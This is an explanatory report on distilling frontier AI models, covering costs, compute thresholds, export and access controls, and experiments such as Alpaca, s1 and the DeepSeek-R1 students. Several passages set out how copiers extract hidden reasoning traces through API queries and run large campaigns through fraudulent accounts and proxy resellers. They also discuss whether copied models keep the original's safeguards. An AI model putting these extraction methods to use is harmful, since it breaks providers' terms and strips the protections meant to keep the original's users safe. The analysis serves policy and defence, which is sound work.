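# Can AI governance keep pace when frontier models are cheap to imitate?

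## How models are copied, and which controls assume that copying is hard

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models, usually to get a smaller version that costs less to run. A firm can also distil a competitor's model without access to its internals, by sending it questions and training on the answers, which gives the firm's own model some of the competitor's abilities. A student trained this way to reproduce the behaviour of another developer's model is called an imitation model.

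Copying models matters to governments because much of AI governance assumes that advanced capabilities are scarce. Some rules apply to models that took an enormous amount of computation to train. Other limits, many set by the companies themselves, restrict who may use the strongest models and for what. If a competitor can reproduce a strong model cheaply, both kinds of control may fail to cover the capabilities they were meant to limit. Whether they fail depends on how good the imitations are and on exactly what can be reproduced cheaply.

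### A firm that trains on its rival's answers

Suppose a company has a chatbot that writes poor software, and a rival sells one that writes excellent software. To imitate the rival's chatbot, the company first needs a model to train, called the student. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make such a model. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet an assistant. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network.

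The company can skip this stage by starting from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

The rival's model is the teacher. The rival keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests and receive replies. The company opens accounts, sends in programming tasks and stores each task with the reply. It throws out the bad answers, which is fairly easy with code because a computer can run the code to test it. The company then uses supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer to each task more probable. With enough varied examples, the student starts to handle new tasks the way the teacher does.

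The reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, is the most valuable output for a copier to collect. Providers now mostly hide or summarise these traces, but copiers try to get them anyway. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists several methods. A copier can ask the model for its working along with the answer, submit draft working for it to improve, or have it grade an answer and explain the marking in full.

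A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student makes its own attempts and receives a reward for good ones. The teacher grades the attempts, but this saves less computing power. The research newsletter Interconnects points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the student has to generate the attempts itself, and that this uses most of the computing power in reinforcement learning.

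"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. In the technique that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a student model learns to match a teacher model's whole probability distribution. If the teacher gives one word a 70% chance of coming next, another 20% and a third 10%, the student trains on all three numbers. An API customer normally sees only the chosen word, so a student trained through the API learns less from each exchange than one trained inside the company that owns the teacher. Interconnects uses the term "training on synthetic data" for the outsider's version. The broader usage of "distillation" is now standard, and it covers everything the imaginary company did above.

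Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Training on a model's outputs against its owner's terms of use is unauthorised distillation. The companies call it "illicit distillation" or "distillation attacks", though Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reserves "distillation attacks" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns. The technical steps are the same whether or not the model's owner has agreed. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method on its list also has harmless uses, which makes copying hard to detect.

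### Theft, rediscovery and training on outputs

Someone can also copy a model by stealing its weights, which gives them all of its abilities. *The Closing Window*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Barnett, 2026), puts the size of the top open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips. The defence against theft is physical, network and personnel security.

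Rediscovery needs no contact with the original model. Other developers reach the same ability through their own training, helped by published research, leaks, hired staff or simply by having the same idea. This also gets cheaper over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As hardware prices fall, each dollar buys more operations, and as algorithms improve, the same number of operations yields better performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, since more people can afford a given level of performance. The same improvements let the biggest spenders buy more performance than before, so they keep finding new abilities as older ones spread.

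Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, gives the follower neither that model's weights nor the method used to build it. This is one reason Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, rejects the word "theft" for the practice. Distillation also depends on an existing model that can still be queried. For that reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it cannot directly advance the frontier, though it can speed the spread of abilities even from models whose weights are secret. Cheaper chips help leaders and followers alike, but a rival model's outputs are most useful to a firm that is behind.

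In practice, developers combine these routes. A developer may do excellent research of its own and also train on answers from a rival's model, and no one can tell from the finished model how much each contributed. The question of cheap imitation concerns only what the rival's answers contributed.

### Controls that count computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use these thresholds as a proxy for capability and risk. Thresholds are practical because only a few companies can do training runs of that size, and only once or twice a year, so the duties don't apply to anyone else. Large runs are also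 hard to hide. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), proposals to govern compute share the assumption that frontier training needs big, detectable clusters of chips.

Limits on chip exports also assume that copying a model is hard, but they apply one step earlier, by keeping the hardware from certain countries. They suit governments because agencies already know how to write a technical threshold and license shipments against it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that the reasoning behind these limits treats compute, which is a bottleneck for frontier research, as a measure of how easily someone could turn a model into a weapon.

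According to Barnett, a compute threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters to train and any model that someone can train below the threshold is harmless. Distillation mainly affects the second condition. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) uses the term "adjusted compute" for the compute that a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without reusing earlier models.

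In an example with invented figures, a firm spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model and then fine-tunes it on a rival's answers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so the total is about 5.05 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half the European threshold of 10^25. If the resulting model performs like one that would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch, its adjusted compute is twice the threshold, but a rule that counts only the firm's own operations does not cover it. Experiments would have to establish whether training on answers alone can improve a model that much.

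Compute thresholds would become less effective even if nobody copied models. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the low end, an ability that now requires ten times the threshold would fall below it in a little over two years. So a capable model below the threshold is not, by itself, evidence of distillation.

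For chip export controls, the dispute is whether copying a model reduces the need for advanced chips or requires them. The newsletter Interconnects describes a rival's API as a shortcut to more compute, because the rival's chips generate the training data and getting into a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. Anthropic, which supports export controls, had argued in the post that prompted the Interconnects piece that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, so restricting them limits both imitation and independent training. Both can be right about different stages. Collecting a model's answers takes few chips of one's own, while pre-training a base model and running reinforcement learning take a great many. Export limits would then slow a copier without stopping it, by an amount that depends on how much a model can learn from answers alone.

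### Controls that guard the interface

An access control is any limit on who may use a model, what they may use it for, or what it reveals to them. Some providers refuse service to whole regions. For example, Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Providers also check identities, filter requests and answers, hide reasoning traces, or release a risky model only to selected customers. These controls all assume that customers can use a model's abilities only through the provider's service, and lose them when the provider closes their account.

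To prevent copying through an API, a provider has to know who is using it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes a grey market of "transfer stations", proxy services that resell access to American models while hiding the real user. The provider also has to notice in time that someone is collecting answers, or make the answers too poor a source of training data to be worth collecting. This second condition is harder to meet, because an answer good enough for a paying customer is usually good enough to train on. A provider could withdraw its API and offer the model only inside its own products, but Interconnects predicts that no leading developer will give up such a basic product soon.

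Providers use refusal training, filters and account checks to try to prevent harmful use. Filters and account checks are part of the provider's service, so a model trained on the provider's answers does not inherit them. It might learn to refuse to some extent if the copier's data includes refusals. Anthropic considers it unlikely that models built through illicit distillation keep the original protections. Sokhansanj treats this as unsettled and wants government testers to find out whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them. Anthropic has a commercial reason to see copies as dangerous, but its concern is plausible because a firm that wants coding ability has no particular need to collect refusals.

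When access control fails, other controls can fail too. If the copier publishes its student as an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and closing the copier's accounts won't stop people who have downloaded the model from using it. They can also modify it on modest hardware, far below any compute threshold.

### What "costs almost nothing" can mean

The claim that copying a frontier model costs almost nothing is easiest to defend if it refers only to the fine-tuning run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on reasoning traces from its sibling model R1. That figure excludes the cost of pre-training V3. The report also mentions cases in which researchers used as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

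People who call imitation cheap may instead mean that the whole model is cheap, which is a much larger claim. The full cost would include the base model, failed experiments, staff and the teacher model's answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained by distillation. An open-weight base model is nearly free to the firm that downloads it, but somebody paid for it, and the firm depends on somebody continuing to pay for such models.

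A low price does not imply that the copy is as good as the original, though some people who call models cheap to imitate may mean this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the ability of the copy, or "student", depends partly on how many of the original model's answers the copier can collect and how much compute it has for training. Interconnects reports that researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs, for reasons that are hard to predict. The newsletter also describes a time when Anthropic's Sonnet model was ahead of its larger Opus, which it attributes largely to Anthropic having distilled Opus well. A student can therefore overtake its teacher, but in that case Anthropic owned the teacher and had advantages that an outsider lacks.

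A copy that is worse than the original model in most subjects could still defeat a compute threshold, or make a regional ban pointless, if it is good enough at one dangerous task, such as breaking into computer systems. An average score over many subjects can hide that skill. But a $10,000 fine-tuning run threatens neither kind of control if it produces a fluent chatbot with no new dangerous skill.

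### Gene synthesis

Gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA from a written sequence without a natural sample to copy, has also fallen steeply in price. It was once slow and expensive, but a customer can now send a sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Dangerous viruses remain as dangerous as before. Governance came to centre on provider screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer before shipping. Pilz and colleagues mention such screening as a way to keep people from making dangerous pathogens even when the necessary knowledge is widely available.

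## What an imitation costs

A copier pays for the teacher's answers, the computation that trains the student on them, and everything else the student needs. The number of answers the copier has to buy depends on how much the student learns from each one.

### What a student loses when it sees only text

In classical distillation the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If p(a) is the probability that the teacher gives to token a, and q(a) is the student's, training tries to make the distillation loss as small as possible:

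L = −Σ p(a) log q(a), summed over every token a in the vocabulary

The loss reaches its minimum when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. An API customer sees only the chosen token, x, so the student trains on the ordinary next-token loss instead:

L = −log q(x)

This is the same formula, with the teacher's probabilities replaced by 100% for the chosen token and zero for all the others. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent result for whole answers. Matching the teacher's distribution over whole answers would require a sum over every possible answer, which is too long to compute. Developers instead sample one answer and treat it as the only one, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced this shortcut for machine translation.

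In the earlier example, the teacher gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Suppose the student currently gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. If the student trains on the full probabilities, training raises the first word's probability, leaves the second's alone and lowers the third's. If it trains only on the teacher's text, the third word appears one time in ten, and each time, training raises a probability that was already too high. These errors would average out if the student trained on hundreds of the teacher's continuations of the same passage, because the next-token loss, averaged over many samples, equals the distillation loss. But in long answers almost no passage occurs twice.

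The missing probabilities contain useful information. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of an image classifier shown a BMW. The classifier may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a far larger one than "carrot", and a student model can learn from this which things look alike. Such probabilities can be as small as one in a million, so Hinton and colleagues divided the teacher's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. This flattens the distribution, which gives unlikely answers more influence on training.

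Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could learn about 3s because the large network's probabilities for other digits reflected how much each of them resembled a 3. Training on only the large network's chosen labels would have taught it nothing about 3s.

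Text has other drawbacks as training material. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), text mixes the teacher's decisions with its style, so a small student has to learn both at once. A student that trains only on the teacher's writing also never practises recovering from its own mistakes, so its errors can build up over a long answer.

A copier can make up for some of this with more queries. Yan and colleagues cut off their student's answers at random points and had the teacher finish them. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the teacher returns written corrections to the student's own answers. Both methods work with a closed model. Collecting more answers of the same kind helps less. When Yan and colleagues doubled a set of 50,000 mathematics answers, their student's score did not change on the 2024 edition of a US high-school competition and rose by 2.8 points on the 2025 edition.

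### When distillation beats ordinary training

Even with the teacher's full probabilities, distillation does not always take less compute than training a model without a teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. From the results they fitted a formula that uses only the student's size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's prediction error to predict how well the student will predict text. The teacher's size and amount of training data mattered only through their effect on that error.

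"Distillation Scaling Laws" found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's data or compute budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training does as well or better. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training always gives the better model for the same total compute.

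A copier easily meets the condition about the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues divide the compute used in distillation into training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. A firm that distils a rival's model pays to train the student itself, but pays API prices instead of the cost of running the teacher. It contributes to the cost of training the teacher only through whatever share the provider has built into those prices.

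However, the best model on the market may not be the best teacher. Past a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student because the student could no longer match it. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this "capacity gap" to a difference in how well the two models can learn, not just in their size.

These results apply only loosely to copying through an API. The students were trained from scratch on general English web text with the teachers' full probabilities, and all of the models were small by current standards. A copier who sees only text will probably learn less from each token than the formula predicts.

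### Alpaca in 2023

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) made cheap imitation famous. The team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 similar examples for less than $500, or about one cent each. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on these examples, which took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

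The total of under $600 covers the data and one training run, but not Meta's spending on LLaMA. Taori and colleagues named a strong base model and good instruction data as the two obstacles for an academic group, and acknowledged that Meta had removed the first. Alpaca was a small model even for its time, so the $600 is a historical figure, not an estimate of what copying a frontier model costs now. Even then, the data cost more than the training.

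### A student with 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek published enough detail about a larger case to work out its cost. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning several open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces and answers produced with an intermediate version of R1. One of these models was Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32.5 billion parameters according to Qwen, Alibaba's model team. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens.

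By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Training the base model therefore took about 6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion = 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's dataset had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. One pass through it takes about 6 × 32.5 billion × 4.3 billion = 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP. DeepSeek made two to three passes, so training on the dataset took roughly 1,400 to 2,100 times less compute than training the base model.

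To convert this to money, the table below assumes that training achieves 40% of a chip's peak speed, which is about 10^15 operations per second for the H100 or H800 class. It also assumes a rent of $2 per chip per hour, the price DeepSeek used for its own accounts.

| Training stage | Operations (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 18 trillion tokens | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.4 million | $4.9 million |
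| Fine-tuning, one pass | 8.4 × 10^20 | 580 | $1,200 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1,170 | $2,300 |
| Fine-tuning, three passes | 2.5 × 10^21 | 1,750 | $3,500 |

Even if the chips ran at half the assumed efficiency, three passes would cost only about $7,000. The fine-tuning is cheap under any reasonable assumption, and it adds almost nothing to a count of training compute.

The dataset cost more than the fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that creating the dataset took 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000. This may be where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* got its $10,000 figure for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on R1's reasoning. DeepSeek ran its own models at cost, whereas an outsider paying an API price of, say, $15 per million tokens would spend about $65,000 on 4.3 billion tokens. The real bill would be higher, because DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning question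 and kept only the correct ones.

DeepSeek's paper describes training these students by ordinary fine-tuning on text sampled from R1, which is what an API customer would do. The main difference is that DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning traces, which a customer of a closed model would have to extract or do without. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats the students as cases of classical distillation, in which the student sees the teacher's probabilities, but that does not match DeepSeek's description.

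### The price of campaign-scale data

The largest known copying campaigns used far more data than this. Anthropic disclosed three campaigns in February 2026, and the two largest, which it attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot AI, totaled more than 16 million exchanges. Interconnects guesses that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, or 150 to 400 billion in total. For comparison, the research model Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on a dataset of 20 billion tokens, and Interconnects considers a tenfold increase reasonable for such a dataset.

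The cost of that much text depends on the list price of the teacher:

| Assumed price per million tokens | 150 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.75 million | $2 million |
| $15 | $2.25 million | $6 million |
| $25 | $3.75 million | $10 million |

At most of these prices, the text would cost millions of dollars, about as much as the base model in the previous example. By the same conversion as before, training the 32-billion-parameter student once on a million tokens costs about 27 cents, so at $15 per million tokens, buying the text costs about 55 times as much as training on it once.

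The companies may have paid much less than list price. The table applies one rate to every token, but providers usually charge less for the text a customer sends than for the text the model writes, and in coding work the customer sends a lot. NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, so the more a team uses it, the less each token costs. Someone with stolen credentials would pay the provider nothing. The agencies don't say how large the savings were. If the savings were 80%, the middle row of the table would fall to between $450,000 and $1.2 million.

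However, copying costs more when the copier discards some of the answers it buys, and resellers may add a fee. A company that trains its own frontier models can still afford the highest figure in the table, but a university group or a lone developer could not afford any of these amounts.

A useful dataset can also be much smaller. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which according to Interconnects probably had a negligible effect on the company's next model. If those exchanges were as long as the others, they contained 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens and would have cost $22,000 to $56,000 at $15 per million tokens. The upper estimate is close to the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. A dataset of this size may be too small to change a frontier model that already has extensive training, but large enough to teach a weaker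 model a particular skill.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's V3 model, the base for R1, became the best-known example of cheap frontier AI because of its reported training cost of about $5.6 million. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek calculated this figure by pricing about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips at $2 an hour. DeepSeek also stated there that the figure covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments.

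The three US agencies object to a different omission, the "true cost" of the data that DeepSeek distilled from American models, though they don't estimate it. Their advisory lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teacher models for V3 and R1. All three came out months after DeepSeek had released V3 and R1, so they could have contributed to later versions but not to the training run that cost $5.6 million. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could have contributed to that run.

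Even so, API bills would probably not change the figure much. To double it at $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 370 billion tokens, close to the top estimate for the two largest campaigns of the following year combined. The agencies have a stronger point if "true cost" means what the American companies spent to build the teacher models. API fees don't cover that in full, and DeepSeek could not have produced equivalent data itself for the price of the queries.

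*DeepSeek-R1* gives $294,000 as the total cost of turning V3 into R1. That includes $82,000 for R1 itself, $10,000 for the dataset and $202,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone. This smaller DeepSeek figure is just as easy to misread, because it excludes the cost of V3. The paper's table also lists no cost for the trials that DeepSeek first ran on a smaller model with older chips.

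### What the copier still has to pay for

With distillation, the last step of training takes only a few thousand dollars of computing, which is negligible for any company in this business. Distillation also replaces most of the work of writing good answers, which human experts or a model the company built itself would otherwise have to do.

Reinforcement learning still takes a lot of compute, because the student has to generate its own answers. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers, each of which could run to tens of thousands of tokens. This took 101,000 GPU-hours, nearly 60 times the estimate above for three passes of fine-tuning.

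The copier also needs questions to ask the teacher and environments for the student to practise in, such as a software project with tests that score each attempt automatically. A teacher can supply some of this, as text-davinci-003 did when it expanded Alpaca's 175 starting examples into 52,000. But Epoch AI expects that companies with little compute will still have to set up environments and do the reinforcement learning themselves, even if they distil.

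The cost of failed experiments is harder to estimate because companies seldom publish them. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than Anthropic, still use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs. If copying spared a company most of its research, experiments should take up only a small share. Companies also need experiments to learn how to use a teacher model's answers well.

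Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a company approach the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy, but one of the better data points is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with about six times fewer training tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch AI treats six as an upper limit for this case. The savings can be much larger for a firm that wants only one narrow ability. Epoch AI's overall estimate is a better guide than the ratio of 1,400 to 2,100 in the Qwen example, which compares fine-tuning with pre-training and leaves out most of what a competitive developer has to do.

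The base model is the largest item in the worked example, and the one a copier can most easily avoid paying for. DeepSeek did not have to spend the equivalent of $4.9 million on Qwen2.5-32B, because Alibaba had already trained it and published the weights. But companies that publish weights may stop doing so. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning further towards closed releases and that Meta was wavering over whether to publish its next models. Copiers could keep using the weights they had downloaded, but once those weights fell too far behind, copiers would have to pay for a new base model themselves.

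## Experiments on how good imitations are

Researchers measure what a student model learns from a teacher model's answers by comparing the student with the same model before training, or with another student that differs in one respect, such as size, data or teacher. Outsiders can't make these comparisons for a commercial copying campaign, because they never see the copier's model without the copied answers. Experiments therefore give the clearest evidence on the quality of imitations, though most use students much smaller than a frontier model.

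### Students that learned ChatGPT's style

After Alpaca, many people expected cheap imitations to soon match the best commercial models. In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of Meta's LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on varying amounts of ChatGPT output, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, 2024). Most of the data came from conversations that ChatGPT users had already posted online, which the researchers could collect without the API.

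About 70 paid raters compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They judged roughly 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions, programming and school mathematics, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Using a larger base model improved the results, but training on more data of the same kind did not.

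The raters had mostly responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before imitation training. After 150 million tokens, the student did so 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. Nearly all of the student's answers also had an authoritative tone. In one example about a machine-learning method, the student gave an overview, a numbered list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong.

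Imitation worked better when the researchers trained a student model for a single task. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia and summarize 200,000 online posts, then trained a separate student model on each set.

| Model and training data | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untrained | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 28.7 |
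| LLaMA 7B, data for the task | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B, untrained | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B, broad ChatGPT data | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B, data for the task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

On factual questions, the targeted data closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller student and nearly two-thirds for the larger one. The broad data widened the gap for both. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge and ability from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them. They warned that a student trained to imitate answers it has no basis for may learn to guess.

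The students did pick up some of ChatGPT's caution. As the imitation data grew, they produced less toxic text because they had learned to decline similarly to ChatGPT. However, a test for offensive language does not measure whether a model would refuse to help with a weapon.

The experiment tested only supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat answers. The researchers acknowledged that using the teacher model for reinforcement learning or choosing the questions more cleverly might work better.

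### One thousand reasoning traces

By 2025, copiers had stronger open-weight models to start from, and teacher models that wrote out long reasoning before answering. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked how few reasoning traces were needed to train a good student model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model answer each one. They dropped the questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, and chose 1,000 that covered 50 subject areas, favouring long traces.

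The resulting dataset had 4.7 million tokens, about a thirtieth as many as the largest one in the ChatGPT experiments. Fine-tuning the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $14.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests. AIME is a competition for strong US high-school students, MATH has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

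| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, made to think longer | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (teacher) | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |

To make s1 reason for longer, the researchers kept it from stopping and added the word "Wait" to its reasoning, which often led it to find its own mistakes. This brought its AIME score within one problem of its teacher's.

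The choice of examples mattered a great deal. In one comparison, a student trained on the 1,000 selected examples scored 50.0% on AIME, while one trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and gave a score of 53.3%, but the test had only 30 problems, too few to distinguish that score from 50.0%.

However, a dataset of 1,000 examples costs more than its size suggests, because the researchers used the length of each trace to select examples and so had to generate traces for the whole pool first. At an average of 3,600 tokens per trace, the pool comes to about 212 million tokens, which would cost around $3,200 at an API price of $15 per million. On the other hand, the answers did not have to be right. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct by the researchers' own grading, so a copier may spend less on discarded answers than one would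 expect.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few examples suffice because the student had already seen a lot of reasoning in pre-training, and fine-tuning merely activates the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same model, presents this explanation as a finding, but it is still a hypothesis because the experiment used only one starting model. Alibaba had also already trained that starting model as an assistant, so it was not a raw base model. DeepSeek addressed a similar concern by repeating one of its own reinforcement learning experiments on an older Qwen model, which was released before the first reasoning model and so could not have learned from reasoning traces.

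### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek trained students of different sizes on the same data, about 800,000 examples from R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores for them, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
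| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The largest Qwen student scored 91% as high as its teacher on AIME and 87% as high on GPQA. The smallest beat GPT-4o in mathematics but was well behind it in science. In programming, it trailed GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench but had a higher rating on problems from the contest site Codeforces, 954 against 759. DeepSeek's description of this model as better than the best closed-source models is too broad, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both beat it on GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

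R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The 32-billion-parameter student therefore takes up about a twentieth of the space but needs almost as much computation per token. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

Other properties of the base model matter besides its size. A student built on Llama, with 70 billion parameters, scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student, which has less than half as many parameters. The Llama student did better than the Qwen student on GPQA, scoring 65.2%.

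A weak student can also make up some of the difference by doing more work on each question. When DeepSeek took 64 answers from the 7-billion-parameter student and kept the most common one, its AIME score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%. This beats R1's average for a single attempt, though R1 also improves with voting, to 86.7%. The method needs questions with short answers that a program can compare, so it would not help much with an essay or a large piece of software.

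The student and R1 both fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the copying did not transfer an ability from a model above the threshold to one below it. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a student could do as well without a teacher. It took the same 32-billion-parameter base model and gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH, 55.0% on GPQA and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled student scored higher on all four tests, by 25.6 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench.

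This is the clearest evidence that a teacher's answers can improve a student more than a large amount of the student's own practice. However, the distilled student benefited from the reinforcement learning DeepSeek had already done on R1. A copier gets that benefit and pays only for the answers, while the company that builds the first such model has to do the reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

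A copier can also combine imitation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its student models, though it expected this to help. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open family of models, shows how much later training can add. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% on AIME 2025 after fine-tuning on other models' reasoning traces, 70.7% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 78.1% after a long run of reinforcement learning. Its score on a hard test of following precise instructions rose from 37.0% to 68.1% over the same stages.

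In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert says he thinks distillation is most useful when a company moves into a new field and needs a first set of good answers. The company then goes through a long process of filtering, generating more data and reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation's share of the final performance has shrunk as companies have expanded reinforcement learning.

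### Why imitation worked better in 2025

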